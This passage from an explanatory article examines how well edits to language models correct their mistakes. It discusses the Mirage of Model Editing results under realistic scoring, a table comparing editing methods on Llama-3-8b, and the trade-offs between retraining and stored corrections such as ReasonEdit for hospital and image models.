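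To get around this, Hase and colleagues trained a language model from scratch on sentences about a partly invented world. Because they had set the rules of that world (for example, that people who had studied at a school of architecture were likely to be architects), they could calculate exactly how each belief should change after an edit. The edits changed the statements they targeted, but the model's probabilities for related facts consistently differed from the calculated ones.

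They also object that almost all tests of editing turn true answers into false ones. Earlier research found that inserting a falsehood is easier than correcting a mistake, so such tests may make editing look more useful than it is.

### Success under realistic testing

Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Mirage of Model Editing*, tested editing on models' real mistakes. They collected 19,249 questions from three widely used sets, kept those that each model had answered wrongly, and edited the model to give the right answer. The first model they tried then answered correctly 38.5% of the time, averaged over six editing methods, whereas earlier papers had reported about 96%.

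Most of the gap came from how researchers had scored the answers. A language model writes one word, or piece of a word, at a time, and each depends on the ones before it. In the usual test, the software supplies the correct earlier words even if the model got them wrong. For example, one question asks whom the photographer Grete Stern married, and the answer is Horacio Coppola. If the model begins with "Pablo", the software replaces this with "Horacio". If the model then produces "Coppola", it gets half credit for an answer it would not have given on its own. The test also stops the model after two words, so anything it would have added can't lower its score.

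Yang and colleagues let the model write its own complete answer, then had another language model judge whether the answer was correct. The table shows the results for Llama-3-8b on questions it originally got wrong.

| | Usual test | Realistic test | Realistic test, question reworded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limited retraining (FT-M) | 100% | 56% | 58% |
| ROME | 99% | 69% | 57% |
| MEMIT (extends ROME to many facts) | 97% | 65% | 57% |
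| WISE (adds a separate memory) | 91% | 12% | 14% |
| GRACE (stores edits separately) | 100% | 2% | 10% |

The two methods that leave the original weights unchanged did worst, mainly because the edited models gave the right answer and then added something false. A doctor reading such an answer might not know which part to believe.

Each figure in the table comes from a model with a single edit, and these single edits seldom changed unrelated answers. A hospital would need to make corrections continually, but when the researchers applied 1,000 edits to the same model, one after another, average success fell to about 10%.

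The models had 7 or 8 billion parameters and date from 2023 and 2024, so the exact figures may not hold for current models. But the faults in the usual test would inflate the results for any model. The right answers came from existing question sets, whereas a real expert would sometimes supply a wrong answer, and none of these scores would detect the mistake.

### Ways to limit the damage

Developers can retrain the model instead of editing it. In the realistic test, limited retraining, a much simpler method than ROME, did about as well on reworded questions. Fuller retraining can correct a tendency that affects many answers, but it needs examples that contradict the error. When the error is a shortcut, people can often collect or make these examples, by photographing city cars in the country or erasing a hospital's marker. Fuller retraining also takes longer, and the retrained model needs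 to be tested again.

Another response is to keep corrections outside the model and supply them when they are relevant. ReasonEdit, the 2026 method that stores an expert's reasons, does this and did well in its developers' tests. Qiu and colleagues also reported a 99% success rate for GRACE on the corrected questions, while Yang and colleagues found 2%. The two figures don't contradict each other, because the tasks and models were different, but the gap is a reason for other researchers to test ReasonEdit on longer answers.

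Stored corrections can also interfere with one another. To keep the store small, ReasonEdit merges entries that lie close together and combines their text. If two doctors disagreed about similar patients, the model might receive both opinions. However, a hospital could read the stored text and delete an entry, while a change to the weights is much harder to inspect or undo.

Whatever the method, someone can compare the model's performance on each group before and after each correction. Checking only the average, or only the worst group, would miss the kind of harm Li and colleagues found. But there can be many groups. Two shortcuts that are each present or absent divide the examples of each class into four groups, and ten divide them into 1,024. Some of these groups will also be tiny. When two independent shortcuts each agree with the label 95% of the time, only 0.25% of examples break both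 patterns, so a test set of 1,000 would contain two or three.

Software can create more examples for some of these groups. Alavi describes a system that examines a model's mistakes, identifies features that may have caused them, and alters images to test each possibility. It did very well when it could choose from a library of exact alterations. When it had to generate the alterations itself, it still outperformed ordinary training on five of six image sets, but by a smaller margin.

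Changing the background can test a correction to an image model because a car remains a car when the background changes. But changing a patient's record to show asthma doesn't show whether the patient would have survived at home. A hospital that corrects its pneumonia model can check whether scores have risen for asthmatics and inhaler users, and whether any other group's scores have changed unexpectedly, but it needs patient outcomes to learn whether the new scores are right.
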